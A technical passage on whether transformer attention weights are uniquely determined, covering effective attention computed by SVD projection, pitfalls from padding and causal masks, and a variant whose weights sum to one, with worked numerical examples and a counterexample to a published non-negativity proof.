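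These results show that the remedy barely hurts performance on this kind of task, but that may be because the task makes little use of attention. Heads with keys of a single number did about as well as any, even though the attention scores in such a head must put the tokens in the same order, or its reverse, for every query. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that harder tasks need longer keys.

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) supports this suspicion. It proves that a head can produce any positive attention matrix if its keys have at least as many dimensions as the text has tokens and the token vectors are linearly independent. With shorter keys, a head cannot produce some attention matrices for some sets of token vectors. The paper recommends making the head size equal to the text length, which is the opposite of shortening the keys.

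In their comparison of versions of BERT-large, raising the number of heads from 8 to 32 cut the size of each head from 128 to 32. The F1 score on SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, fell only from 90.89 to 90.45. The comparison changes the number of heads and the sizes of keys and values together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of key size.

The drop in performance can be much larger on other tasks. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) tested transformers on in-context regression, where the model must infer a numerical function from examples in its input. Across a range of model sizes, the transformers could not solve the task unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension.

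A low-rank score matrix can still produce many different attention weights after the softmax. If the keys are two-dimensional and lie at different points on a circle, a long enough query pointing at one of them puts almost all the weight on that token. Each token can therefore attend to any one other token, no matter how many tokens there are.

*On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2021) proves a more general result of this kind. It covers sparse attention matrices in which each row and column has at most a fixed number of nonzero weights, and the nonzero weights in a row differ by at most a fixed ratio. A head with fixed query and key matrices can approximate any such matrix, given a suitable input, and the key size it needs grows only with the logarithm of the text length. The same holds for models in which tokens attend only to earlier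 ones.

This theorem doesn't show that the head output could stay the same under alternative weights, because it obtains each attention matrix by changing the input, which would normally change the value vectors too. Its constants are also large. Suppose the target matrix for a 512-token text has one nonzero weight per row, and the approximation only has to keep the other weights below a tenth of that one. The bound then requires keys with about 4,300 dimensions, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a head with 64-dimensional keys.

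### Longer value vectors

The second remedy is Bhardwaj and colleagues' variant, which uses value vectors of 512 numbers and adds the head outputs together. For texts of up to about 380 tokens, the left null space of its value matrices contains only zero, so it doesn't matter which weights the model can produce. The table compares the test accuracy of the modified and standard encoders on five of the datasets.

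| Dataset | Standard, d_k = 1 | Standard, d_k = 64 | Modified, d_k = 1 | Modified, d_k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.884 | 0.803 | 0.888 | 0.877 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.643 | 0.574 | 0.599 | 0.592 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 0.675 | 0.659 | 0.683 | 0.663 |
| Yahoo! Answers (topics) | 0.695 | 0.616 | 0.697 | 0.688 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.924 | 0.887 | 0.925 | 0.907 |

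At d_k = 64, the modified encoder was more accurate on all five, with the clearest gain on IMDB (0.877 against 0.803). But it is also larger, with 8 × 512 × 512, or about 2.1 million, parameters in its value matrices, compared with 8 × 512 × 64, or about 262,000, in the standard layer. Bhardwaj and colleagues say the extra parameters may be why accuracy falls less with longer keys. They didn't compare the modified encoder with a standard one of equal size, so their results don't show that identifiable weights caused the higher accuracy.

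When each key is a single number, the advantage mostly disappears, and the standard encoder did better on SST. Shorter keys reach about the same accuracy on these tasks without the extra parameters that longer value vectors require. With longer value vectors, however, one can verify that the attention weights are unique for a given text by computing a rank, whereas the argument for shorter keys relies on counting dimensions.

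### One text or all texts

A trained model has fixed query and key matrices, so it can produce only one set of attention weights for a given text. An alternative set is reachable if a head of the same size, with different query and key matrices, would produce it for that text. If the token vectors are linearly independent, which is possible for up to 768 tokens in BERT-base, suitable matrices can produce any desired queries and keys. But the head must also use those matrices for every other text.

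Counting dimensions again indicates how quickly other texts remove this freedom. The scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, which in BERT-base is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) recall in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* that d × d matrices of rank a form a family of a(2d − a) dimensions, here 94,208. Each token in a text adds 64 equations, so about 1,470 tokens supply as many equations as unknowns. Three texts of 512 tokens should therefore be enough to rule out nearby alternatives for the matrix, if the value vectors and the head's output are known.

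Several papers prove exact results assuming the output is known for every input. Henry and colleagues showed that for a single softmax head with at least two tokens and a nonzero value matrix, the outputs determine both the query-key product and the value matrix. The separate query and key matrices remain undetermined, because multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse (suitably transposed) leaves the product, and therefore the attention weights, unchanged.

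Layers with several heads have a further symmetry, since reordering the heads changes nothing. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) set out to find every case in which two sets of multi-head parameters define the same function. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) restate the resulting theorem in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. If all the matrices have full rank and no two heads share a query-key product, two such sets can differ only in the order of the heads and by invertible transformations inside each head.

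Tran and colleagues also treat rotary position encoding, which many recent models use. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so most invertible transformations would no longer cancel. For 64-dimensional heads, the freedom within the query-key product falls from 4,096 dimensions to 64.

In *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) calculates that 1/(2H) of the query and key parameters in ordinary heads are redundant, where H is the number of heads. For BERT-base, which has twelve heads, this is about 4%. Some bias terms are also redundant. For example, a bias added to every key adds the same amount to every score in a query's row, and the softmax removes it.

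Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) show in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* that a finite number of chosen inputs is enough to recover a single attention head whose output is one number. Like Sarangi and colleagues, they begin with one-token inputs. They then use two-token inputs to find attention weights, and the log-odds of each weight give a linear equation for the query-key product. The number of inputs needed grows with the square of the token dimension. They also show that this method can't in general recover several heads.

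Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, avoid this by changing what has to be recovered. Heads with the same query-key product always have the same attention weights, so their contributions merge into one, and contributions that cancel disappear. The outputs on all three-token inputs determine what remains, apart from the order of the heads. Kim and Kim say that Brunner and colleagues' result applies to a different access model. The two results are compatible because the outputs on many inputs can determine something that a single text leaves undetermined.

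For stacks of multi-head layers, Sarangi and colleagues assume that one can also observe every layer's output. They show that, for d-dimensional tokens and h heads, d(2h + 1) + 1 suitably chosen inputs then determine the function of almost every such network. With BERT-base's dimensions, that is 19,201 inputs of at most 65 tokens each. The 65-token maximum equals d_v + 1, the greatest length at which a single text can determine a head's weights.

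The problem was still unsolved at the start of 2026 for the case without access to the intermediate layers. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) listed the identifiability of deep non-linear attention as open. Konda's theorem on stacks of single-head layers has since proved a conjecture by Henry and colleagues, who had confirmed its predicted dimensions numerically for two layers. The proof covers softmax and other smooth normalizations that a power series can describe.

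The theorems differ in what they assume.

| Work | Network | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | One layer, one head | At least two tokens, nonzero value matrix |
| Tran and colleagues | One layer, several heads | Full-rank matrices, different query-key products |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | One layer, one head, output of one number | Freely chosen inputs, nonzero value vector |
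| Kim and Kim | One layer, several heads, output of one number | Freely chosen inputs, exact arithmetic, heads with equal products merged |
| Sarangi and colleagues | Several layers, several heads | Outputs of all layers observed, rare exceptions |
| Konda | Several layers, one head each, no masking | Nonzero combined value map, score matrices with a nonzero symmetric part |

All six theorems allow inputs made of arbitrary vectors, whereas a language model receives only the vectors of its vocabulary and positions. Bhattamishra and colleagues and Kim and Kim extend their methods to one layer followed by a simple feed-forward network, but none of the theorems covers a complete transformer such as BERT. Within these limits, if two heads produce different attention weights but the same output for one text, their outputs must differ on some other input.

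## Computing effective attention

Brunner and colleagues defined effective attention as a projection, and Sun and Marasović gave the steps for computing it in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. For BERT, this takes one matrix decomposition for each head on each text. The result is the set of weights with the smallest Euclidean length that reproduces the head's output. Raw weights that produce the same output have the same effective weights, so a token that gets no raw attention can still have a sizable effective weight.

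### The procedure

The method uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a product of three others:

V = UΣWᵀ.

For a text of n tokens, U is an n × n matrix whose columns u₁, …, uₙ are perpendicular unit vectors. Each column is a direction in which the attention weights could change. W contains the corresponding directions for the head output, and Σ contains the nonnegative singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which software lists from largest to smallest. Moving the weights one unit along uⱼ changes the output by a vector of length σⱼ. If σⱼ is zero, the output stays the same, so uⱼ lies in the left null space.

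V has min(n, d_v) singular values. When the text has more than d_v tokens, the last n − d_v columns of U have no corresponding singular value, so they also lie in the null space.

For one head and one text, the steps are:

1. Run the model and take the head's value matrix V and attention matrix A, leaving out any padding (filler tokens that bring the texts in a batch to the same length).
2. Compute the SVD of V.
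3. Count the singular values above a small threshold. This count, r, is the rank.
4. Collect the first r columns of U in a matrix U₁ and compute A⊥ = AU₁U₁ᵀ. Each row of A⊥ is the effective attention of one token.
5. Check that A⊥V equals AV up to rounding error.

In the three-token example with values 0, 1 and 2, V is a single column. Its only singular value is √5, the length of that column, and u₁ is (0, 1, 2)/√5. For the raw weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the dot product with u₁ is 0.6/√5, so the effective weights are

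(0.6/5)·(0, 1, 2) = (0, 0.12, 0.24).

The output is 0.12·1 + 0.24·2 = 0.6, as before. The raw weights (0.7, 0, 0.3) also give an output of 0.6, and they have the same effective weights, (0, 0.12, 0.24). The second token's raw weight in that row is 0, but its effective weight is 0.12. The first token has the largest raw weight in both rows, but its effective weight is 0 because its value is 0. The effective weights sum to 0.36 rather than 1 because this projection does not preserve row sums.

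### Subtracting the null part or keeping the rest

Sun and Marasović compute the same thing from the other side. They take the singular vectors that span the left null space, project the attention row onto each of them, and subtract the projections:

a⊥ = a − Σⱼ (a·uⱼ)uⱼ,

where the sum covers only the null vectors. In the example, two such vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, −1)/√5. The projections of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) onto them are (0.6, 0, 0) and (0, 0.08, −0.04), and subtracting both leaves (0, 0.12, 0.24). The two methods always agree, because the columns of U together span all possible rows of n weights. Whatever does not lie along the null vectors must lie along the others.

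Two details of the published recipe can cause errors if implemented literally. The recipe takes the null vectors from the rows of U, but in this decomposition they are columns. It also sets the number of null vectors equal to the number of zero singular values, but the example has no zero singular values and its null space has two dimensions. This count is correct after padding the list of singular values with zeros to n entries.

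Software can introduce the same error. The machine-learning library PyTorch can compute a reduced decomposition, which saves memory by leaving out the columns of U that have no singular value. For a 512-token text in BERT-base, the reduced U has 64 columns instead of 512. If V has rank 64, all 448 null vectors are missing. A program that subtracts null vectors then has none to subtract and returns the raw attention. PyTorch's current function, *torch.linalg.svd*, computes the full decomposition by default, but the older *torch.svd*, now deprecated, returns the reduced one.

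This mistake passes the check in step 5 because raw attention reproduces the output exactly, but running the code on the three-token example can reveal it. Keeping the columns with nonzero singular values, as in step 4, avoids the mistake because the reduced decomposition contains all of those columns.

Individual null vectors have no meaning on their own. According to the PyTorch documentation, different hardware can return different singular vectors for the same matrix, and the extra columns of U are an arbitrary basis. The projection is the same for every basis, so the effective weights don't depend on which one is returned.

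### The threshold for zero

To allow for rounding, Bhardwaj and colleagues treat a singular value as zero unless it exceeds

max(n, d_e) × ε × ‖T‖₂.

Here d_e is the length of a token vector (512 in the paper's model), and ε is 1.19209 × 10⁻⁷, the relative precision of 32-bit numbers. ‖T‖₂ is the largest singular value of T, the value matrix multiplied by the head's block of the output matrix. NumPy's rank function, *linalg.matrix_rank*, uses the same formula with the dimensions of its input matrix. For V with 128 tokens and 64 columns, its threshold is about 0.0015% of the largest singular value.

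This threshold allows only for rounding errors in the decomposition itself. If the data contain larger errors, NumPy's documentation suggests a tolerance close to the size of those errors. Recent language models often run in 16-bit formats such as bfloat16, in which rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. PyTorch's SVD accepts only 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, so one has to convert the value vectors first, but conversion does not undo the earlier rounding. Value vectors that would be exactly dependent without that rounding can then appear independent at the default threshold.

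The choice of threshold for treating singular values as zero can change the effective weights abruptly. Suppose two tokens have value vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), and all the raw weight is on the first. The singular values are about 1.41 and 0.0007, a ratio of 0.05%. With the default threshold, both count as nonzero, so the effective weights equal the raw weights, (1, 0). With a threshold of 0.1% of the largest singular value, the smaller one counts as zero, and the effective weights become almost exactly (0.5, 0.5). The output changes only slightly, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.0005).

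One can also set the threshold to the largest change in the head's output that one considers negligible. A short derivation, which is not from the papers cited here, shows why this works. Removing the part of a row a that lies along uⱼ changes the output by |a·uⱼ| times σⱼ. Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so a row's Euclidean length is at most 1. Removing every direction whose singular value is at most τ therefore changes the output by at most τ. Computing the effective weights at two or three thresholds is also useful, because a pattern that appears at only one of them depends on a nearly arbitrary cutoff.

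### What it costs

Sun and Marasović measured how long BERT-base took to process five datasets with raw attention and with effective attention in its place.

| Dataset | Raw attention (min:s) | Effective attention (min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0:29 | 0:58 |
| MRPC | 0:45 | 1:27 |
| QNLI | 10:59 | 21:05 |
| SST-2 | 1:41 | 3:20 |
| STS-B | 2:54 | 5:53 |

Evaluation took about twice as long in all five cases. The paper attributes the extra time to computing the SVD for each of the 144 heads and to the additional matrix multiplications. It recommends using only part of the data if speed is a problem. The slowdown is modest for an analysis that one runs only occasionally.

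Decomposing V instead of T takes less computation and gives the same effective weights if the head's block of the output matrix has full rank. According to the documentation of Lucid, a small machine-learning library, the computation for an SVD grows with the square of the matrix's shorter side times its longer side. For 512 tokens in BERT-base, V is 512 × 64 and T is 512 × 768, so by this count decomposing T takes 96 times as much computation.

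Projecting the attention matrix onto the remaining basis columns also gives effective attention, without subtracting the projection onto the null vectors. With 512 tokens and rank 64, projecting onto the 64 remaining columns takes about 34 million multiplications, compared with about 235 million for the 448 null vectors. At 128 tokens, both groups have 64 columns, so the two methods take the same number of multiplications.

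The projection can also be computed without the SVD, since it needs only a set of perpendicular vectors that span the columns of V. When those columns are independent, the QR decomposition provides such a set, and PyTorch's documentation describes it as much faster. Naim and Asher use Gaussian elimination to find a basis for their own variant of the projection, and their models' predictions stayed the same up to calculation error. The SVD's advantage is that it also gives the rank of V.

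### The shortest weights that give the output

This section derives a simple interpretation of the projection by applying standard linear algebra to attention rows. The derivation is not a result from the papers on effective attention.

Let b be any row of n numbers, positive or negative, that gives the same output as a. Then b differs from the effective row a⊥ by some x in the left null space. Since a⊥ is at right angles to that space, Pythagoras' theorem gives

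|b|² = |a⊥|² + |x|².

The row b is shortest when x is zero, so effective attention is the shortest row that reproduces the output. In the example, the raw rows (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.7, 0, 0.3) have squared lengths of 0.44 and 0.58, and the effective row has a squared length of 0.072.

Finding the shortest solution of an underdetermined system is a textbook problem. *Mathematics of Data Science* and *Numerical Linear Algebra* both solve it with the pseudo-inverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse that exists for every matrix; *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes it as a way to select one solution when there are many, and *Numerical Linear Algebra* (2024) computes it from the SVD by inverting only the nonzero singular values. *SEAM* (2026), a paper on scientific machine learning, includes a proof that the shortest solution is unique. If V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of V, then

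a⊥ = oV⁺.

This formula uses only the head output o and the values V, so one can compute the effective attention without the raw weights, queries, keys or softmax. It also provides an independent check on a program, since most numerical libraries have a pseudo-inverse function.

Brunner and colleagues considered defining effective attention as the shortest row of weights that gives the same output and sums to one, but found it unclear how to interpret such a row. The definition they chose also selects the shortest row with the same output, but doesn't require its weights to sum to one, so the same question applies. Nothing in the way a transformer works makes the shortest row more faithful to the head's computation than other rows with the same output. The projection does provide a single row to represent them all.

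### Effective weights as a function of the values

The pseudo-inverse can also be written as V⁺ = (VᵀV)⁺Vᵀ. Substituting this into the formula for a⊥ gives the effective weight of token j as

c·vⱼ, where c = o(VᵀV)⁺.

The vector c has d_v numbers and is the same for every token in the row. In the example, VᵀV is 0² + 1² + 2² = 5, so c is 0.6/5 = 0.12. Each effective weight is then 0.12 times the token's value.

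Tokens with equal value vectors therefore get equal effective weights, even if all the head's raw attention is on one of them. A token whose value vector is zero gets an effective weight of zero. A token whose value vector is twice another's gets twice the effective weight, and a token whose value vector is the average of two others' gets the average of their effective weights.

Tokens with opposite value vectors get opposite effective weights, which is one way negative weights arise. For example, if two tokens have values 1 and −1 and raw weights 0.75 and 0.25, the output is 0.5 and the effective weights are 0.25 and −0.25. With its raw weight, the second token contributes 0.25·(−1) = −0.25 to the output, but with its effective weight it contributes (−0.25)·(−1) = +0.25. The sign of an effective weight therefore does not show whether the token raised or lowered the output in the head's actual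 computation.

The projection is also equivalent to a least-squares linear regression, without an intercept, that predicts each token's raw attention weight from the d_v numbers in its value vector. The predictions are the effective weights, and the residuals are the null component. For raw weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and values 0, 1 and 2, the fitted slope is 0.12, the predictions are (0, 0.12, 0.24), and the residuals are (0.6, 0.08, −0.04).

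Effective and raw attention are the same in short texts because a regression with 64 predictors can fit up to 64 independent data points perfectly, leaving no residuals. Brunner and colleagues found the two identical in BERT for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) also reports that they coincide for short inputs. In longer texts, the regression has more data points than predictors, so it can no longer reproduce a weight that is high for one token and low for others with similar values.

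If a head puts all its weight on one token, its effective weight on that token is the corresponding diagonal entry of U₁U₁ᵀ. The diagonal entries of a projection matrix sum to its rank, so their average is r/n. With rank 64, a raw weight of 1 therefore becomes, on average over all the tokens the head could have attended to, 0.5 in a 128-token text and 0.125 in a 512-token text. The effective weight is higher than this for tokens with unusual value vectors and lower for tokens with typical ones.

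The token a head attends to may not get the largest effective weight. In the three-token example, a head that attends only to the second token has an output of 1 and effective weights of (0, 0.2, 0.4), so the third token has twice the weight of the second. Effective attention will thus tend to look more spread out in longer texts, even if the heads attend just as sharply as in short ones, so a flat effective heatmap is weak evidence that a head draws on many tokens.

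### Padding

Programs usually process texts in batches and pad the shorter ones to a common length. A mask gives the padding tokens an attention weight of zero, but these tokens still have value vectors. If their rows remain in V, the projection can give the padding tokens nonzero effective attention.

Suppose a text has one real token followed by one padding token, each with value 1. The raw weights are (1, 0), and the output is 1. Projecting with both values gives effective weights of (0.5, 0.5), because tokens with equal values get equal ones. Half of the effective attention is on a token that the head could not use. If the padding is removed first, V has a single entry, and the real token's effective weight is 1, the same as its raw weight.

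The output is 1 in both cases, so the check in step 5 does not reveal this error either. One has to delete the padding tokens' rows from V, and their rows and columns from A, before the decomposition. Setting their effective weights to zero afterwards is not enough. In the example, it would leave (0.5, 0), which gives an output of 0.5 instead of 1.

Padding can also make unique weights appear non-unique. For a 40-token text, the null space of V may have zero dimensions. Padding the text to 128 tokens gives V 128 rows, but its rank is still at most 64, so its null space then has at least 64 dimensions.

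Many of the texts in this research are short enough for this to matter. Brunner and colleagues report that the texts in the development set of MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs, have 26 to 92 tokens and average 58. Sun and Marasović include MRPC among their datasets, use a maximum length of 128 and define n as the maximum input length. They don't mention removing padding. Without padding, raw and effective attention should coincide for most texts of up to 64 tokens, so if they left it in, part of the difference they found on short texts would come from the padding.

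### Causal masks

GPT-type models have a similar problem with later tokens, which a causal mask hides from earlier ones. Suppose the two values are the same as before, 1 and 1, but both tokens are real. The first token can attend only to itself, so its raw weights are (1, 0). Projecting with the full value matrix again gives (0.5, 0.5), which puts half the effective weight on the second token.

With a causal mask, each row of the attention matrix needs its own projection. For the i-th token, one computes the projection from only the first i value vectors and applies it to the first i weights. If a layer limits attention to a window of nearby tokens, one uses the value vectors in that window. BERT has no causal mask, so a single projection is correct for all the rows.

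Separate projections take much more computation. By Lucid's formula, with 64-dimensional values, decomposing the first i value vectors for every i up to 512 takes about 250 times as much computation as one decomposition for the whole text. Solving for the vector c takes less, because the matrix VᵀV is always 64 × 64 and each new token adds only one term to it. A program can update the matrix at each row and solve a small system for c. However, the eigenvalues of VᵀV are the squares of V's singular values. If a singular value is 0.006% of the largest, its square is only a few billionths of the largest square. That is below the precision of 32-bit numbers, so this method needs 64-bit arithmetic.

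Even correctly computed effective attention is hard to compare across the rows of a causal attention matrix. If the value matrix has rank 64, the first 64 rows usually equal the raw attention because their value vectors are independent. In later rows, the projection removes more and more of the raw attention. A weight of 1 on a single token becomes 0.64 on average in the 100th row and 0.128 in the 500th. A heatmap of effective attention for a long text would therefore fade towards the bottom even if the head attended to one token equally sharply in every row.

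## Choosing a projection that keeps the weights summing to one

Effective attention reproduces a head's output, but its weights can be negative and usually don't sum to one, so they can't be read as shares of importance. Naim and Asher propose a variant, efficient attention, whose weights sum to one in each row. These weights can still be negative, as a three-token example shows, although Naim and Asher claim they never are. Another advantage of efficient attention is that adding the same vector to every value vector leaves it unchanged, whereas effective attention changes.

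### Why effective attention changes the sum

Effective weights can be negative, and can sum to less than the original total, because the regression behind them has no intercept. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2 and raw weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the fitted line must pass through zero at value 0, so the first token's weight falls from 0.6 to zero. With other values, the line can drop below zero at some token even though all the raw weights are positive.

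Brunner and colleagues accepted both problems because they wanted to remove everything in the left null space, and a projection that also preserved the sum would leave some of it behind. They add that attention may not need to be a probability distribution for analysis, and that the signs of the effective weights might contain useful information.

Naim and Asher disagree because an attention layer mixes information from different tokens, and they consider such mixtures "difficult if not impossible to interpret" when some weights are negative. They want to use the weights to explain how a prediction would have changed under different attention, and they argue that people find such explanations most plausible when the weights form a probability distribution.

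### Adding a column of ones

The algorithm for efficient attention is the same as for effective attention, except that it appends a column of ones to V and projects the raw attention row onto the column space of [V, 1]. In regression terms, the column of ones is an intercept. The residuals of a least-squares regression with an intercept sum to zero, so the predictions, which are the projected weights, have the same sum as the raw weights, which is 1.

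In the example, the rows that change neither the output nor the sum are the multiples of (1, −2, 1). The dot product of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) with this row is 0.4, and the row's squared length is 6. The null component is therefore 0.4/6 times (1, −2, 1), or (0.067, −0.133, 0.067). Subtracting it leaves

(0.533, 0.333, 0.133).

These weights sum to 1, up to rounding, and the output is still 0.333·1 + 0.133·2 = 0.6.

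Standard regression algebra gives a simple formula for the result. If m is the plain average of the n value vectors, the efficient weight of token j is

1/n + c·(vⱼ − m),

where the vector c is the same for every token in the row. In the example, m is 1 and c is −0.2. A token whose value vector equals the average always has an efficient weight of 1/n. If the head output itself equals m, then c is zero and all the weights are 1/n. This happens for the raw weights (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), which give an output of 1. Uniform efficient weights are therefore no evidence that the head spread its attention evenly.

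The formula also shows that subtracting m from every value vector, projecting as before and then adding 1/n to each weight gives the same result as including the column of ones. This is safer because the column of ones has length √n, about 23 for 512 tokens. If the value vectors are small, that column produces by far the largest singular value, and a threshold set relative to that value can discard directions that matter.

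The column space of [V, 1] contains that of V and has at most one more dimension. The space of efficient attention therefore contains that of effective attention, although Naim and Asher describe the containment the other way round. Efficient attention retains at least as much of the raw attention as effective attention does, but hardly more in a long text. If a head in BERT-base puts all its weight on one token out of 512, the average efficient weight of that token is 65/512, or 0.127, compared with 0.125 for effective attention. Like effective heatmaps, efficient heatmaps therefore look flatter in longer texts.

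### Efficient weights can be negative

Naim and Asher state that efficient attention can't have negative weights for any number of tokens from two upwards. To test this, take the same values, 0, 1 and 2, with raw weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). A softmax produces these weights from scores of about 4.58, 0 and 0, so they are perfectly ordinary. The calculation is:

1. The dot product with (1, −2, 1) is 0.98 − 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.97.
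2. Dividing by 6 gives 0.1617, so the null component is (0.162, −0.323, 0.162).
3. Subtracting it from the raw weights leaves (0.818, 0.333, −0.152).

The result sums to 1 and gives the correct output, 0.03, but the third weight is negative. The raw weights fall steeply from the first token to the second, so the regression line fitted to all three points is below zero at value 2. With these values, the third weight is negative whenever the first token's raw weight exceeds the third's by more than two-thirds.

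Naim and Asher's proof uses induction on the number of tokens. It assumes that the raw weights are positive, the efficient weights sum to one, the null component sums to zero, and these last two components are orthogonal. The counterexample satisfies all four conditions.

The proof is correct for two tokens. In that case, the null component has the form (x, −x), and it is orthogonal to the efficient weights only if x is zero or both efficient weights are 1/2. No weight can be negative in either case.

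The error is in the step from n tokens to n + 1. Naim and Asher write one token's entries in terms of the others and then apply the n-token result to the rest, but the remaining entries no longer satisfy that result's conditions. For instance, without its first token, the three-token counterexample has efficient weights of 0.333 and −0.152, which sum to 0.182 instead of 1. The null entries are −0.323 and 0.162, which don't sum to zero, and the two pairs aren't at right angles.

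Negative weights are also common at BERT's dimensions. Suppose a head puts all its attention on one token, and let h be that token's efficient weight. Because the method is an orthogonal projection, the squares of all the efficient weights in the row sum to h. The other weights then sum to 1 − h, and their squares sum to h − h², or h(1 − h). If none of them were negative, the sum of their squares could not exceed the square of their sum, (1 − h)². But h(1 − h) is greater than (1 − h)² when h is between 1/2 and 1, so in that range at least one weight must be negative.

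In BERT-base, h averages 65/n if [V, 1] has its full rank of 65, so the average is above 1/2 for texts of 66 to 129 tokens. A softmax never puts all the weight on one token, but a row that comes close enough still gets negative weights after projection. In longer texts, negative weights are not guaranteed when h is at its average, but they are still likely. With 512 tokens and h at its average, the other 511 weights have a mean of 0.0017 and a standard deviation of about 0.015. They can all be positive only if a few of them are much larger than the rest.

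### Removing the effect of a value bias

The column of ones does solve a different problem, which arises when a model adds a bias b to every value vector, as BERT does. The attention weights sum to one, so the head output becomes aV + b, and the bias shifts the output by the same amount whatever the head attends to. Naim and Asher leave biases out, so the following derivation is not one of their results.

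Adding b to every value vector adds a multiple of the column of ones to each column of V. The column space of [V, 1] already contains the column of ones, so neither that space nor efficient attention changes. The column space of V alone usually changes, and effective attention changes with it. The table shows this for the raw weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

| Values | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
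|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | (0.2, 0, −0.2) | (0.533, 0.333, 0.133) |
| 0, 1, 2 | (0, 0.12, 0.24) | (0.533, 0.333, 0.133) |
| 1, 2, 3 | (0.114, 0.229, 0.343) | (0.533, 0.333, 0.133) |
| 100, 101, 102 | (0.329, 0.332, 0.335) | (0.533, 0.333, 0.133) |

The constant affects which token has the largest effective weight, whether any weight is negative, and how even the weights are. This makes it hard to interpret the signs of the weights, which Brunner and colleagues hoped would be possible.

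The constant can also depend on how the model is implemented. A programmer could remove the bias from the values, multiply it by the head's block of the output matrix, and add the result to the layer's output. The model would compute the same function with the same raw attention, but its effective attention would be different.

Efficient attention is the shortest row that sums to one and gives the head's output. Brunner and colleagues considered this definition but set it aside because such a row still contains a part that has no effect on the output. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, this part is the difference between the efficient and effective weights, (0.533, 0.213, −0.107), and its product with the values is zero. If we add 1 to every value, the product becomes 0.64, so whether this part affects the output depends on the constant added to the values. A softmax also can't add or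 remove this part alone, because doing so would change the sum of the weights.

Efficient attention is therefore the better of the two projections for comparing heads or models, as long as one treats its weights as signed numbers. The choice matters most when the value vectors share a large component. If the column of ones is a linear combination of the columns of V, the two methods give identical weights.

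### Experiments on recurrent classifiers

Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on the classifiers from *Attention is not not Explanation*, which use a bidirectional LSTM instead of a transformer. This recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each token. One attention layer averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The hidden states take the place of the value vectors, and each text has only one attention row. Naim and Asher say they had no space to test modern transformers but expect similar results.

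In this set-up, the projection should leave most texts' weights unchanged. *Attention is not not Explanation* uses the hyperparameters of Jain and Wallace, whose LSTM has a hidden size of 128. If that is the size for each reading direction, as is usual, each token's hidden state has 256 numbers, the same as in Jain and Wallace's two other encoders. The projection then removes nothing from the weights of a text with up to 257 tokens, unless the hidden states are linearly dependent. The average text is shorter than this in all four datasets. Even with only 128 numbers per token, IMDB is the only dataset whose average text would be long enough for the projection to change its weights.

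| Dataset | Average tokens | Difference in predictions, raw and efficient weights | Wasserstein distance, original and adversarial efficient weights | Relative distance, original and adversarial efficient weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.02 | 0.0047 | 0.33 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 0.02 | 0.0236 | 0.70 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.02 | 0.0066 | 0.15 |
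| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.03 | 0.0288 | 0.29 |

One experiment replaced the raw weights with efficient weights and compared the predictions. The third column of the table gives the root-mean-square difference, which Naim and Asher attribute to calculation errors. Both sets of weights give the same average hidden state by construction, so the predictions must agree if the program is correct. Effective attention would also pass this test, as would any of the infinitely many alternative rows. The agreement therefore checks the code but doesn't show whether the efficient weights explain the prediction.

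The same applies to Naim and Asher's proposition that a model with efficient weights is "strongly equivalent" to the original, since it also follows from the equal outputs. The differences of 0.02 to 0.03 are surprisingly large, because rounding in 32-bit arithmetic would normally cause errors of around a millionth. The computation of the projection may have been numerically unstable.

Another experiment used adversarial weights. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, these come from a second model trained to match the original's predictions while attending to different tokens. Naim and Asher conclude that the original and adversarial weights have nearly the same efficient projection. The algebra guarantees this only when two rows of weights produce the same average from the same hidden states. The adversary has its own encoder, so it has its own hidden states, and it can match a binary prediction,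 which is a single number, without producing the same average. On SST, where texts average 19 tokens, the projection should leave both rows unchanged, so any difference between them should remain.

The conclusion rests on the small Wasserstein distances in the table, which measure how far the values of one distribution must move to turn it into another. Naim and Asher's appendix also reports a relative distance, the length of the difference between two matrices divided by the sum of their lengths. It is 0 for identical weights and can't exceed 1. Two rows of equal length that put their weight on entirely different tokens have a relative distance of 0.71, and the average on 20 Newsgroups is 0.70. Naim and Asher consider this measure less robust, and sensitive to the size of the dataset, but by this measure the projections clearly differ.

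Their remaining experiment helps explain the disagreement. They replaced every weight a with 1 − a, projected the result, and compared it with the efficient attention of the original weights. Suppose the Wasserstein distance compares the sizes of the weights and ignores which tokens they belong to. For n positive weights that sum to one, the distance between the weights and their complements is then exactly 1 − 2/n, however the weights are distributed.

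| Dataset | 1 − 2/n at the average length | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| AG News | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| SST | 0.89 | 0.88 |

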